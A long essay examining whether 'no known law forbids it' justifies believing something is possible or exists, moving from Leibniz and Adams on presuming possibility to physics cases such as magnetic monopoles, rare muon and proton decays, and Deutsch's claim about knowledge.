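3. Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary: ◇□N → □N.
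4. Whatever is necessary is true: □N → N.

Line 3 assumes that what is necessary doesn't vary from one possible situation to another. Adams accepts the result, and so would many philosophers who deny that God exists, so the dispute is entirely about whether N is possible.

Artosi and Sartor (2022) report in *Betting and Presuming* that Leibniz claimed to have a proof that God is possible but doesn't seem to have trusted it much. He fell back on a presumption, arguing that since nobody had proved God impossible, everyone should take God to be possible, and so to exist. He added that nobody ever would prove God impossible.

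In 1671 Leibniz had also tried to prove that presumption should favour possibility. He argued that for a thing to be possible we need only suppose it, but for it to be impossible we must also suppose its opposite. Impossibility therefore requires more, and we should presume whatever requires less. On Blank's reading, Leibniz is comparing a list of conditions with a longer list that contains it. A round square, for example, must meet every condition for being a square and also a condition that contradicts them. For every impossible thing there is therefore a possible thing with a shorter list of conditions.

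This is true, but it shows only that squares are easier than round squares. It doesn't show whether a particular list, such as the one that defines God, contains a conflict. If anything, a longer list has more room for conflict, and the list that defines a being with every perfection is very long.

### A claim and its denial

Adams's main objection is that the rule leads to a contradiction. Some claims are true if they are so much as possible, and mathematical claims are like this, because a false one could not have been true. Take Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes:

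1. If the conjecture is possible, it is true.
2. If its denial is possible, the denial is true.
3. Nobody has proved the conjecture impossible. By Leibniz's rule we should presume that it is possible, and so, by line 1, that it is true.
4. Nobody has proved the denial impossible either. By the same rule and line 2, we should presume that the denial is true.

So the rule commits us to both. Contingent claims, which could have been either true or false, don't create this conflict. It may rain in Hanover tomorrow and it may not, and we can consistently accept both possibilities.

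The claim that a Necessary God exists is like Goldbach's conjecture in that, if it is possible, it is necessarily true and its denial is impossible. Nobody has conclusively proved either the claim or its denial impossible, so anyone who applies the presumption of possibility to both must accept that a Necessary God exists and that none does.

The same trouble can arise in physics. On one definition that Gyenis describes, a physically possible world must have exactly the laws that ours has. So if a law forbids tachyons in one physically possible world, a law forbids them in all such worlds, including ours. Nobody has disproved the claim that some law forbids tachyons, so by Leibniz's rule we should presume it possible and conclude that tachyons are forbidden. But nobody has disproved the opposite claim either, so by the same rule we should conclude that no law forbids them. The rule supports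 the defender of tachyons only if it is applied to the second claim and not the first.

Artosi and Sartor think that Leibniz's proof of 1671 answers Adams. They argue that it takes more for God to be impossible than to be possible, so we may presume that God is possible but not that God is impossible. But Adams's opponent can presume that "no Necessary God exists" is possible without presuming that anything is impossible. By Leibniz's standard, that takes nothing more than supposing it.

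### Attempts to repair the rule

Leibniz spoke of presuming that *beings* are possible, so perhaps the rule should cover only claims that something exists. That would exclude "No Necessary God exists" and remove the immediate contradiction. Adams replies that two existence claims can also conflict. One is that there is necessarily a conscious being that depends on nothing else for its existence. Another is that there is necessarily an unconscious being, like Plato's Form of the Good, on which everything else depends. If both claims were true, the two beings would be distinct, since only one is conscious, and the conscious being would both depend and not depend on the unconscious one. Nobody has conclusively disproved either claim, and each is true if it is possible, so the narrower rule still leads to a contradiction.

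An atheist might prefer a rule that favours non-existence. Adams finds such a rule consistent but not believable. Suppose mathematicians have just begun studying some property of whole numbers and know almost nothing about which numbers have it. Under that rule, we would presume that no number from 35,357 to 35,368 has it. But if the property turned up at random in half of all numbers, the chance that all twelve lacked it would be 1 in 4,096. Many people do believe that no even number breaks Goldbach's conjecture, but that is because mathematicians have checked so many even numbers.

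A more promising repair is to presume that claims are contingent. We already know that Goldbach's conjecture and the existence of a Necessary God aren't contingent, so the rule would be silent about both, as it should be. The trouble returns through other claims that entail them. Adams gives a pair:

- "Nobody knows everything about the past." If a Necessary God exists and any God must be all-knowing, this is necessarily false. If we presume that it is contingent, we must conclude that no Necessary God exists.
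- "A Necessary God created giraffes." If no such God is possible, this is necessarily false. If we presume that it is contingent, we must conclude that a Necessary God exists.

Counting the claims that are not contingent doesn't break the tie. There are infinitely many whether or not there is a Necessary God, and probably the same infinite number in both cases.

One could still break it by presuming contingency only for non-modal claims, meaning those that contain no concept of what could or must be the case. The giraffe claim mentions a Necessary God, so it would lose the presumption, and the claim about the past would apparently keep it. One reason to choose this rule is that, if a complete non-modal description is enough to fix each possible world, making as many non-modal claims contingent as we can gives the greatest variety of worlds.

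Adams calls this the most plausible way of settling the matter by presumption, and I agree that it is much better than the others. He rejects it because he doubts that there are enough non-modal claims. If you say that something is a dog, made of steel, or positively charged, you have already said a lot about what it could do. Even knowledge may be a modal concept, since on some theories whether you know something depends on what you would have believed in other circumstances. A follower of David Hume would answer that claims about what could or would happen reduce to regularities in what actually happens. Adams isn't a Humean, so this part of the dispute depends on a much older one about causes.

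But the rule has another weakness that doesn't depend on Hume. It assumes that we ought to presume the greatest variety of possibilities, which is close to what it was supposed to justify. Adams makes a similar complaint about the whole approach, arguing that people are puzzled by how far possibility extends because they don't understand what grounds it. On this view, it would be a prejudice to start by assuming that possibility extends as far as it can.

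### When failing to find an impossibility counts

Adams thinks that a failed search for an impossibility is sometimes evidence that a claim is possible. For example, it seems that the baseball pitcher Fernando Valenzuela could have pitched 35 no-hitters, games in which the other side never gets a hit, in a single year. An important reason for thinking so is that nobody can see why not. This is a good reason because single no-hitters have happened and 35 of them differ only in number, so we would probably have noticed if there were something impossible about it.

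The closure condition can also support a claim that something is impossible. Most people think ideas can't sleep furiously, although they have no strict proof. They can't see what would count as an idea sleeping furiously, and they reasonably assume they would see it if anything counted.

We have no such assurance about travel into the past, or about colours between red and yellow that nobody has ever seen. In the terms used earlier, the detection rate is high for the baseball feat and very low for time travel. Adams recommends staying agnostic in such cases unless one answer follows from, or fits better with, a theory that is attractive on other grounds.

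His historical example is curved space. In the nineteenth century mathematicians showed that the axioms of several non-Euclidean geometries were consistent. This didn't settle whether physical space could be curved, and Kant was among those who had thought that space had to be Euclidean. Anyone who presumed that curved space was possible because they saw no obstacle to it would have had to reject Kant's intuition. But if that intuition was wrong, people are bad at recognising what is possible here, so their failure to see an obstacle meant little. People changed their minds because of general relativity, a successful theory in which space is curved.

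Adams allows that taking curved space seriously before then may have been a good way to do research, but he denies that anyone was entitled to *believe* it possible on those grounds.

### How strong a claim "possible" is

If "possible" means consistent with everything we know, then calling a hypothesis S possible is claiming that no chain of reasoning, however long or ingenious, leads from S and the rest of our knowledge to a contradiction. That claim needs evidence, and hardly anyone who makes it has checked. When pressed, people often say only that S seems plausible to them, which is mostly a fact about them and can't support a far-reaching conclusion.

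"S is possible" and "S is impossible" can both be hard to establish, which is what matters when someone wants to use one of them as a premise. They can't both be improbable, because their probabilities add up to 1, so in that sense they can't both be strong claims.

A better reply is that S and our background knowledge are usually too vague to strictly contradict each other, so they probably don't. This is some evidence that S is possible, but vagueness tends to disappear as people learn more. Herbert's photon-copying laser may have seemed too loosely described to contradict anything until the no-cloning theorem ruled it out.

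It may also seem unfair to make a speaker check S against everything that anyone knows. In conversation, "possible" often means only that S fits what the speaker knows and whatever the listener can point out. People can honestly say this with little effort. Possibility in this sense is enough to justify looking into S, but it doesn't supply the premise that Leibniz needed.

Mathematics has an asymmetry that counts against presuming a claim possible until it is disproved. If a set of axioms is inconsistent, a computer that lists their consequences will eventually print a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it will run forever, and no general test can tell us in advance which case we are in. So impossibility can have a short, conclusive proof where possibility has none. Requiring proof only of impossibility does at least place the burden on the side that can sometimes meet it, but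 that is a reason for choosing who argues first in a debate, and it doesn't make S any more likely to be possible.

### The case against the possibility bias

Many philosophers follow something like Leibniz's rule without stating it. In *The Possibility Bias is not Justified*, Kimpton-Nye (2025) uses "possibility bias" for the habit of demanding a substantial argument for "P is necessary" but little or none for "P is possible". He means mere possibilities, things that could be so but aren't. Ambitious arguments depend on them. David Chalmers, for instance, argues that consciousness isn't purely physical because zombies, creatures physically identical to us but without conscious experience, are possible.

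The usual excuse for the bias comes from Hume, who pointed out that we never observe necessity. We see one billiard ball hit another and the second ball move off, but we don't see that it had to. Kimpton-Nye answers that we don't see that it could have done anything else either, such as loop in mid-air. An empiricist who doubts necessities for this reason should doubt mere possibilities just as much.

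He is right about the loop, but the argument doesn't cover every unrealised possibility. People have seen many billiard balls leave at many angles, depending on how they were struck. That is good evidence that this ball could have gone further to the left if the cue had been aimed differently. No similar evidence supports the loop. So observation does support some unrealised possibilities, those close to what has happened. Adams's no-hitters are another example.

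Kimpton-Nye also rejects several other defences of the bias. Some philosophers build possible worlds out of every combination of simple parts, which makes possibilities abundant, but this approach assumes from the start that every combination is possible. Robert Nozick warned that our imagination did not evolve to survey all possible worlds, so failing to imagine a counterexample to a claim doesn't show that the claim is necessary. Kimpton-Nye agrees, but adds that we have no better reason to trust our imagination when it succeeds.

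Another defence of the presumption is that possibility is logically weaker than necessity. If P is true then P is possible, so a single observation can establish that something is possible but not that it is necessary. Kimpton-Nye replies that philosophers usually argue about cases where everyone already agrees that P is false, so nobody will ever observe P. This reply is less effective for the hypotheses discussed here. Nobody knows that tachyons don't exist, for example, and one detection would prove them possible. This makes possibility, if true, easier to prove than impossibility, but it gives no reason to assume that tachyons are possible before one is detected.

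Kimpton-Nye also suggests that the burden of proof might instead fall on the person who claims that something is possible. Suppose Paul says that water, which is H₂O, could have been something else, and Niamh says that it couldn't. On the standard analysis, Paul's claim requires at least one other possible world, where water isn't H₂O, while Niamh's requires only ours. If we should avoid believing in more things than we have to, Paul has the heavier burden. Kimpton-Nye notes that a theory on which possibilities depend on the dispositions of actual things would also favour Niamh, since a possibility would require some disposition to exist and an impossibility only the lack of one.

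I don't think this argument justifies a presumption of necessity. Niamh need not believe in other worlds, but she must deny that there is any world where water isn't H₂O. Someone who suspends judgement about other worlds should suspend judgement about that too, so caution gives her no advantage. And if we believed that ours was the only world, we would have to accept that everything that happens is necessary, down to the number of crumbs on a table, which is not a cautious view. Kimpton-Nye offers the reversal tentatively and invites others to find a justification he has missed for the bias. His argument that the bias lacks support is stronger than his argument for adopting the opposite bias.

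### Whether conceiving something is evidence

The most popular defence of the bias towards possibility is that whatever we can conceive without contradiction is possible. Hume called a clear idea of a thing "an undeniable argument for its possibility". Kimpton-Nye objects that imagining an observation isn't the same as making one. If I imagine seeing P refuted, I learn something about my imagination, but I still need a reason to think that my imagination is a reliable guide to what is possible. The philosopher Patricia Churchland similarly objects that being able to imagine zombies doesn't show that they are possible.

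Few defenders today would go as far as Hume. Stephen Yablo, in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), compares conceiving to perceiving, which can mislead us but still gives us reason to believe what it presents. Chalmers distinguishes what seems conceivable at first from what would remain so after ideal reflection, and relies mainly on the second. Ideal reflection is a better guide, but only because it would expose any contradiction a thinker could in principle find, and real people have to guess whether their ideas would survive it.

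Being able to conceive of S is still some evidence that S is possible. Trying to conceive of S in detail is a way of looking for a contradiction, so the formula for failed searches applies, where d is now the chance that the attempt would have exposed a contradiction if there were one. If d is 0.3, a 50% probability that S is possible rises only to about 59%.

For Goldbach's conjecture, d is practically zero. We can easily picture a computer announcing an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and just as easily picture a mathematician presenting a proof that there is none. One of these scenes contains an impossibility, but picturing them doesn't help us tell which, because neither picture includes the relevant arithmetic. If we pictured the number itself and a check of every pair of primes, that would be excellent evidence, but it would also be a calculation.

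The zombie case seems closer to the Goldbach case than to the baseball case. People who imagine a zombie picture a human body and then add that it has no experience. They don't picture the physical facts in enough detail to reveal a contradiction, if there is one. Adams's symmetry may also be a problem here. It is easy to conceive that the physical facts necessitate consciousness, and whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. If conceiving of something were enough to show that it is possible, zombies would be both possible and impossible.

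Peter van Inwagen's 1998 essay *Modal Epistemology* made doubts of this kind more common. He accepts that we know everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left, but doubts that we can know what is possible in matters remote from ordinary life. I think this view is roughly right, and it fits the mathematics, since d should be highest where we know the subject well.

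All this concerns whether S is free of contradiction. Conceiving S is a much worse guide to whether the laws of nature allow it, because people can ignore those laws without noticing. Perpetual motion machines violate the laws of thermodynamics, but they are easy to imagine, and inventors have drawn many of them.

### What physical possibility requires

John Norton argues in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* (2022) that a claim about the world is possible only if evidence supports it. This rule would remove the presumption entirely. One of his examples is mountains on the far side of the moon, which were possible in this sense even before any spacecraft had photographed that side, because astronomers could see mountains on the near side and knew something about how they formed. Another is levitating wizards in a universe cut off from ours, which don't meet this standard because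 nothing we know bears on them, even to rule them out. Norton thinks we should say nothing about whether they are possible.

Possibility in this sense comes in degrees and changes with the evidence. In the nineteenth century, oddities in Mercury's orbit were good evidence that there might be another planet closer to the sun. That possibility faded after searches failed to find the planet and general relativity explained the orbit.

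Anyone who wants a yes or no answer must choose a threshold, and Norton admits that the choice is arbitrary. With a threshold of one in a thousand, getting ten tails in a row from a fair coin counts as impossible, because the probability is 1/1,024, but getting nine in a row counts as possible, because the probability is 1/512. Norton concludes that we should report degrees of support instead. That seems right, but it also means that his "possible" is close to what most people would call "not too improbable".

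Norton also claims that what scientists call physical possibilities are possibilities in his sense. Gyenis disagrees, because the laws of a theory allow far more than the evidence supports. He gives the example of an empty universe. All our evidence for the laws that allow it comes from observations and experiments, and any evidence from an experiment is also evidence that there are laboratories. Nobody can collect evidence that supports the laws without also supporting facts about our world, so no evidence for the laws could ever support an empty universe.

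Gyenis and Norton disagree less than they seem to. Gyenis thinks that Norton has misdescribed the standard notion of possibility, but that Norton's own notion, suitably extended, is often closer to what working physicists mean by "possible". In Gyenis's extension, S is possible given some assumption H if H and part of our evidence together support S. One can then ask how well the evidence supports H.

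A stone ball placed on a slope on Mars would start to roll. This example assumes only that such a ball is there, which is quite believable. Norton described a specially shaped dome with a point-sized ball at rest on its peak. Newton's equations allow that ball to start rolling at any moment, in any direction, with no cause. Both scenarios are consistent with Newton's laws, but the dome requires a ball with no size and a surface that can exert arbitrarily large forces, and everything we know about matter is evidence against both.

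Gyenis's test is more useful for judging S than presuming it possible or impossible. Someone who says that no known law forbids S has told us only that S resembles both the ball on Mars and the ball on the dome. To learn which it resembles more, we have to ask what S assumes beyond the laws and what evidence there is for those assumptions. Sometimes, as with Gyenis's imaginary 93-dimensional springs, there will be no evidence either way. S may still be physically possible, but neither side can presume that it is or isn't.

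## From allowed by the laws to existing in nature

Suppose the true laws of nature, including the unknown ones, allow S. Someone who concludes that S must exist somewhere is relying on the principle of plenitude, which the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy named in 1936 and which goes back to Plato. Physicists know it better as the totalitarian principle, "everything not forbidden is compulsory".

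Taken literally, the principle of plenitude implies that unicorns exist, because no law of nature forbids a horse with a horn on its forehead. Kragh quotes the philosopher Alan Baker, who pointed out that plenitude gives us a reason to believe in unicorns, while Occam's razor (the rule against assuming more things than we need) gives us a reason not to.

### Where the slogan came from

Physicists often credit the slogan to Murray Gell-Mann, and some add that he borrowed it from T. H. White's novels about King Arthur. Kragh shows that both claims are wrong. In a 1956 footnote about particles that feel the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei, Gell-Mann wrote that a process takes place unless a conservation law forbids it. (Under a conservation law, some total, such as electric charge, never changes.) He compared this to a totalitarian state, where "anything that is not compulsory is forbidden",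 which reverses the slogan. White did write the familiar version, on a notice outside an ant colony, but only in a 1958 edition, two years after Gell-Mann's paper. Mael Melvin seems to have been the first physicist to state a general rule, in 1960. Kenneth Ford popularised it in 1963 as "anything that *can* happen *does* happen".

Gell-Mann's own version was more careful than the slogan. It covered only processes among particles already known to exist, under a force strong enough to make allowed processes fast. He also warned about undiscovered laws, so he saw that any use of plenitude first requires a step from "no known obstacle" to "no obstacle." He did not apply the slogan to quarks, his best-known idea. For several years after proposing them, he thought they were fictitious, although nothing forbade them.

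### Why quantum mechanics gives the principle some force

In classical physics an allowed process need never happen. In quantum mechanics, an unstable particle can decay in any way that the conservation laws leave open, and each way has a probability that is hardly ever exactly zero. If the probability is p in each trial and there are n independent trials, the chance that the process happens at least once is

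$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-pn}$$

This is close to 1 once n is several times larger than 1/p.

A recent result shows how many trials that can take. The B⁰ meson is a short-lived particle. The Standard Model allows it to decay into two muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, but only by an indirect route, and predicts that this happens about once in 10 billion decays. In 1984 the CLEO experiment could show only that the rate was below 2 in 10,000. Excluding a rate of that size takes roughly ten thousand decays, so CLEO's chance of seeing even one such decay at the predicted rate was about one in a million.

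In November 2026, the LHCb collaboration's *Evidence for the decay $B^0 \to \mu^+ \mu^-$* reported that about 1.1 in 10 billion B⁰ mesons decay this way. The newest data were equivalent to about 360 billion fully observed B⁰ decays, of which the collaboration expected about 26 to yield usable events. The combined result has a significance of 3.2 standard deviations, so background alone would produce an excess this large about once in 1,500 tries. Physicists usually want five standard deviations before they announce a discovery, and data collected after an earlier report of the same decay did not confirm it. Still, after four decades of unsuccessful searches, the decay now seems to happen at the predicted rate.

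Cabello (2026), in *Plenitude of ideal correlations explains quantum theory*, derives quantum theory from a plenitude principle. He starts from theories in which every quantity has an ideal measurement, one that gives the same result when repeated and doesn't disturb any other quantity that can be measured along with it. His principle is that every table of probabilities possible in such a theory could be produced by some experiment. The mathematical framework of quantum theory follows, including the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of measurement results.

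Much of the work is finding out which tables are possible. Cabello's method is to imagine several experiments run together. In one example, five results numbered 0 to 4 form a ring, and no two neighbours can occur together. Considered alone, the ring would allow each result a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2.5. The method takes two independent copies of the ring and pairs result 0 in the first with 0 in the second, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 1 and 4 with 3. Any two of these pairs exclude each other, because results that aren't neighbours in one copy are neighbours in the other. The probabilities of the five pairs therefore add up to at most 1. If each result has probability p, then 5p² ≤ 1, so p is at most 0.447 and the total at most 2.236. This is exactly the quantum maximum. Classical physics allows only 2.

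Cabello then assumes that no further law rules out any of the remaining tables. The success of quantum theory is strong evidence for that assumption, but only for the statistics of repeatable measurements. The principle concerns what an experiment could produce, and Cabello leaves open what an experiment needs in order to produce all of it. The principle does not support the idea that every allowed *object* exists.

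### Objects and histories that need special conditions

The philosopher Mario Bunge proposed a better version of the slogan, quoted by Kragh, in which "all consistent repetitive chance events" are likely to occur in the long run. The word "repetitive" excludes most of the scenarios that people defend with "no known law forbids it".

A B⁰ meson decays without help, and each one is another chance for an allowed decay to happen. The known laws also allow an atom of anti-carbon, but something would have to bring together six antiprotons, six antineutrons and six positrons (the antiparticles of electrons) in a place with no ordinary matter to destroy them. Quantum mechanics gives a probability for each step once those particles are in place, but it doesn't guarantee that they ever will be. Physicists have made small amounts of antihydrogen, the simplest anti-atom, but as far as anyone knows, complex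 anti-atoms don't exist in nature.

Being allowed by the laws is even weaker evidence for a particular history, because each history has only one chance to occur. The laws allow Earth to have no moon, one moon or two. At most one of these can be true at a given time, so most allowed histories must be false. Ford recognized this problem and said that physicists need not look for a law to explain why Earth has one moon and Venus none.

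The constants and ingredients of a theory raise a similar difficulty. Kragh gives the example of early twentieth-century electron theory, which did not restrict the size of the proton's charge relative to the electron's. If all protons are alike, at most one of the allowed values could be real, unless the others occur in other universes. Theories of the 1970s then ruled out any mismatch between the two charges. The earlier theory had left the question open, which is much weaker than showing that unequal charges are possible.

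Some things that the laws of physics allow exist only because people built them. In the late 1960s Victor Veselago worked out the properties of a material with a negative refractive index, which would bend light the opposite way from ordinary materials, and engineers built one decades later. Ari Sihvola, a researcher in the field, has written that all media the laws don't forbid "are there, somewhere". Martin Beech describes negative-index materials as a trick that nature has missed so far, which fits the evidence better.

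### Magnetic monopoles

Cutting a bar magnet in half produces two smaller magnets, each with a north and a south pole. A magnetic monopole would have only one pole. Mitsou (2026), in *Magnetic monopoles*, recounts that Oliver Heaviside included magnetic charges when he rewrote the equations of electromagnetism in 1884, then set them to zero because nobody had seen any.

In 1931 Paul Dirac showed that quantum mechanics has room for monopoles on one condition. When an electron of charge e goes round a closed loop, the phase of its wave shifts by e times the magnetic flux through the loop. If there is a monopole of magnetic charge g nearby, one can measure that flux across a surface that passes above the monopole or across one that passes below it. The two answers differ by the monopole's entire flux, 4πg. The electron has only one wave, so the difference must make no difference to the phase,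 which means that it must be a whole number of full turns:

$$e \times 4\pi g = 2\pi n, \quad \text{so} \quad eg = \frac{n}{2}$$

Dirac showed that if a single magnetic monopole exists anywhere, electric charge can come only in whole multiples of a basic unit, as it does in every free particle we observe. Monopoles would therefore explain a known fact, which is a better argument for them than plenitude, the idea that whatever the laws allow exists. But Dirac also used plenitude, writing that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it".

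Dirac proved that a theory with monopoles is consistent. The theory without them is consistent too, so the known laws also allow a world with no monopoles. Physicists had a theory that gave the rate of decay for the B⁰ meson, but Dirac's theory gave neither the monopole's mass nor an estimate of how many there should be.

Dirac's other guesses of this period were no better. In 1930 he proposed that protons and electrons annihilate each other, only because he saw no reason why they shouldn't, and nobody has ever observed it. In 1931 he predicted the positron from his theory of the electron. He didn't expect to find any in nature, but they turned up the next year. The sample is small, but it suggests that what the laws allow is a poor guide to what nature contains, even for someone who understood the laws as well as Dirac did.

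The case for monopoles improved in 1974, when Gerard 't Hooft and Alexander Polyakov showed that they must be possible in many grand unified theories, which treat the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as aspects of one force. These monopoles would have a mass of at least about 10^15 GeV, tens of billions of times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They also created a problem, because the early universe should have made far more of them than observations permit. Physicists solved it with cosmic inflation, a burst of expansion that would have spread the monopoles very thinly. On this account, monopoles are allowed and probably formed, but the universe we can see may not contain any.

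No search has produced a confirmed detection of a magnetic monopole. On 14 February 1982, a superconducting loop in Blas Cabrera's laboratory at Stanford recorded a jump of exactly the size that a monopole would cause. But monopoles passing through the galaxy's magnetic field would drain its energy, so the field's survival limits how many there can be. A flux high enough to make Cabrera's event likely would be hundreds of thousands of times this limit. Larger detectors never reproduced the event.

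The best limit on the flux of very heavy monopoles still comes from MACRO, an underground detector that ran in Italy in the 1990s. The limit is 1.4 × 10^-16 per square centimetre per second per steradian (a unit of solid angle), or at most about two monopoles a year through an area the size of a football pitch. Rock would have stopped lighter monopoles before they reached MACRO. For these, *Ionization-based search for magnetic monopoles using the NOvA Far Detector* (2025) gives a limit of 8 × 10^-16 in the same units over a wide range of speeds.

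Collider searches show why the detection rate matters. If monopoles are composite objects, as in grand unified theories, the probability of producing them in ordinary particle collisions is reduced by a factor of about 10^238, so a search that finds none is no evidence against them. Production in very strong magnetic fields, such as those between colliding lead nuclei, avoids this suppression. *Magnetic monopole plasma oscillations and implications for TeV blazars* (2026) reports that the MoEDAL experiment at the LHC has used such fields to exclude monopoles lighter than 75 GeV.

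### The missing muon decay

A muon normally decays into an electron, a neutrino and an antineutrino. In the 1950s physicists assumed that the last two were particle and antiparticle of the same kind. If so, they should sometimes annihilate each other during the decay and leave only an electron and a photon. Leon Lederman later said that this decay "conserves everything you can think of." Theories put its rate at about 1 in 10,000 muon decays, but experiments found none.

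This absence was informative because the decay had a predicted rate. With perfect detection, an experiment that watched 100,000 muons decay should have seen ten such events on average, and the chance of seeing none was about 1 in 22,000. Something had to be stopping the decay. If there were two kinds of neutrino, one associated with electrons and one with muons, the pair would not match and could not annihilate. In 1962 Lederman, Melvin Schwartz and Jack Steinberger tested this at Brookhaven with neutrinos from decays that also produce muons. When these neutrinos hit matter they produced muons and not electrons, so they were a separate kind from the neutrinos associated with electrons.

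Afanaciev, Baldini and colleagues (2025), in *New limit on the μ+→e+γ decay with the MEG II experiment*, put the rate of the missing decay below 1.5 in 10 trillion at 90% confidence. This limit is almost 700 million times lower than the old prediction. According to *Future Muon Physics Experiments* (2026), the full MEG II data should be sensitive to rates as low as 0.6 in 10 trillion.

Physicists inferred that nature conserves the number of electron-type particles and the number of muon-type particles separately, but this law is only approximately true, because neutrinos change from one type to another as they travel. With this change added, the Standard Model allows the muon to decay into an electron and a photon about once in 10^54 decays, which is too rarely for anyone to see in practice. If MEG II does record one, the cause will be some particle or force that the Standard Model leaves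 out.

### Proton decay

Physicists once thought that protons could not decay, but now expect that they do. In 1938 Ernst Stueckelberg noted that nobody had seen a proton turn into lighter particles, although no known conservation law prevented it, and he concluded that a new law was needed to explain this. By the 1950s physicists had adopted the conservation of baryon number, which counts protons, neutrons and related particles. The proton is the lightest of these particles, so under this law it cannot decay.

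The grand unified theories of the 1970s did not include that law. In these theories, very heavy particles called X and Y bosons can turn a proton into a positron and a pion. *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026) gives the current limit for this decay, from the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan, as a proton lifetime of more than 2.4 × 10^34 years. For decay into an antineutrino and a kaon, which theories with supersymmetry favour, the limit is 5.9 × 10^33 years.

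*Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) explains that these limits rule out the simplest grand unified theory and the simplest version with supersymmetry, while more elaborate theories survive. Each limit covers only one way a proton could decay, so physicists keep testing others. In *Search for proton decay via $p \to e^{+}\pi^{0}\pi^{0}$*, Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026) looked for a positron with two pions. They found one candidate event, about as many as ordinary neutrinos would produce, and set a limit of 7.2 × 10^33 years.

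The general idea of proton decay is hard to refute because the predicted lifetime rises with the fourth power of the heavy bosons' mass. With the numbers in *Exploring the Supersymmetric Grand Unified Theories with Gauge Mediation* (2026), the present limit corresponds to a mass of about 7 × 10^15 GeV. Hyper-Kamiokande, a much larger detector due to start in 2028, should be sensitive to lifetimes of about 10^35 years, four times the present limit, but this extends the range of masses tested by only about 43%. If a theorist made the bosons eighteen times heavier than the highest mass Hyper-Kamiokande could test, the predicted lifetime would be 10^40 years, which no planned experiment could reach.

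Either baryon number is exactly conserved, or it is occasionally violated, like the separate counts of electron-type and muon-type particles, but too rarely for anyone to have noticed.

### Why absence has taught physicists more than permission

Kragh distinguishes two uses of the slogan. In the positive use, physicists infer that X exists because known laws allow it, as Dirac did with the monopole. In the negative use, they infer that if known laws allow X but X doesn't occur, there must be a reason. This reasoning led to the conservation of baryon number and the second kind of neutrino. Science News' *Murray Gell-Mann’s ‘totalitarian principle’ is the modern version of Plato’s plenitude* adds the example of cosmic inflation, which physicists developed partly to explain the missing monopoles.

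The two uses rest on the same claim, because "if the true laws allow X, X happens" is logically equivalent to "if X doesn't happen, the true laws don't allow it". They differ in what one has to know beforehand. The positive use needs a premise about the true laws, but people can consult only the known ones. The negative use starts from the absence of X, which people can observe and which a thorough search can make nearly certain.

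The negative use has the same limits as the principle itself. It works for processes with many trials and a predicted rate. An object, however, may be absent even though no law forbids it, as with Venus's missing moon. The absence of monopoles led to a theory about the history of the universe rather than to a law forbidding them.

Kragh finds that the slogan appears only rarely in research papers, and then as an afterthought, so it may deserve limited credit. In the muon case, experiments contradicted the rate theorists had calculated, which would have troubled them with or without a principle of plenitude. The slogan probably helped most as a reminder to look at things that fail to happen, which are easy to overlook.

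### Deutsch's claim about knowledge

Technologies need people who know how to make them, and David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, gives this fact a central place in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If the right knowledge is enough to bring about anything that the laws of nature don't forbid, as he holds, then every transformation is either forbidden or achievable. There is no third class of things that the laws allow but that nobody could ever do, however much they knew. His argument runs roughly like this:

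1. Suppose that nobody could achieve some transformation, whatever they knew.
2. That would be a regularity in nature, and a testable one.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. So the laws forbid the transformation after all.

Deutsch's argument is about the true laws of nature. Those laws forbade Nick Herbert's photon copier in 1981, even though almost nobody knew of a law against it, so no amount of knowledge would have made it work. Someone who concludes from Deutsch's argument that S is achievable because no known law forbids it has skipped a step, since a true law might still forbid S.

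Deutsch would struggle to supply that step because he is a fallibilist, meaning he thinks even our best theories may be false. In a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Barnum (2012) objects that fallibilism undermines some of Deutsch's own claims. Barnum's examples concern the interpretation of quantum mechanics, but the objection applies equally to any list of technologies that current theories allow.

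Another problem is that what people can do depends on their circumstances as well as on the laws. General relativity allows Gödel's rotating universe, but no knowledge would enable anyone to turn ours into it. Deutsch could reply that he means transformations with given resources and in a given time, and that the laws forbid this one given our starting point. That would save the claim, but "forbidden" would then cover whatever our situation makes impossible, so checking S against the laws alone would no longer show which class S belongs to.

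The second line of the argument is also doubtful. To test whether a transformation is unachievable *whatever* people know, someone would have to try it with all the relevant knowledge, and nobody could tell that they had it. However many attempts fail, the right idea may still be missing. Deutsch, who follows Karl Popper in rejecting induction, accepts this and blames unsolved problems on missing knowledge. Barnum replies that rejecting induction is "deeply problematic" if it means denying that evidence can make a general law more probable. On the ordinary view, many failed but competent attempts do make it more likely that an obstacle exists, by an amount that depends on how likely they were to succeed without one.

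Even if Deutsch is right, his claim gives no date by which anyone will acquire the knowledge, and no probability that anyone ever will. Thirty years passed between Feynman's talk and Eigler's arrangement of xenon atoms, and Deutsch's claim would have been just as true if the gap had been three thousand years.

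## Why possible does not mean probable

Having no reason to reject a claim is not a reason to accept it. Someone who gives up on plenitude therefore can't fall back on the more modest argument that it is reasonable to believe S because nobody has a reason to reject it. Nobody has any evidence against the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, or against the claim that it ends in 37, but the sensible credence is 50% for the first claim and 1% for the second.

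### Permission to believe

Philosophers disagree about what a belief needs to be reasonable. The epistemologist John Pollock contrasted negative coherence theories, which let us keep a belief until we have a reason to give it up, with positive ones, which require support for every belief. The modest case for S relies on something like a negative theory.

Van Fraassen (1989), in *Laws and Symmetry*, defends a permissive standard for belief with a comparison he takes from the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. Prussian law forbade whatever it did not explicitly permit, while English law permitted whatever it did not explicitly forbid. On a Prussian view of rationality, we may believe only what reason compels us to believe. Van Fraassen prefers the English view, that we may believe anything reason doesn't compel us to disbelieve.

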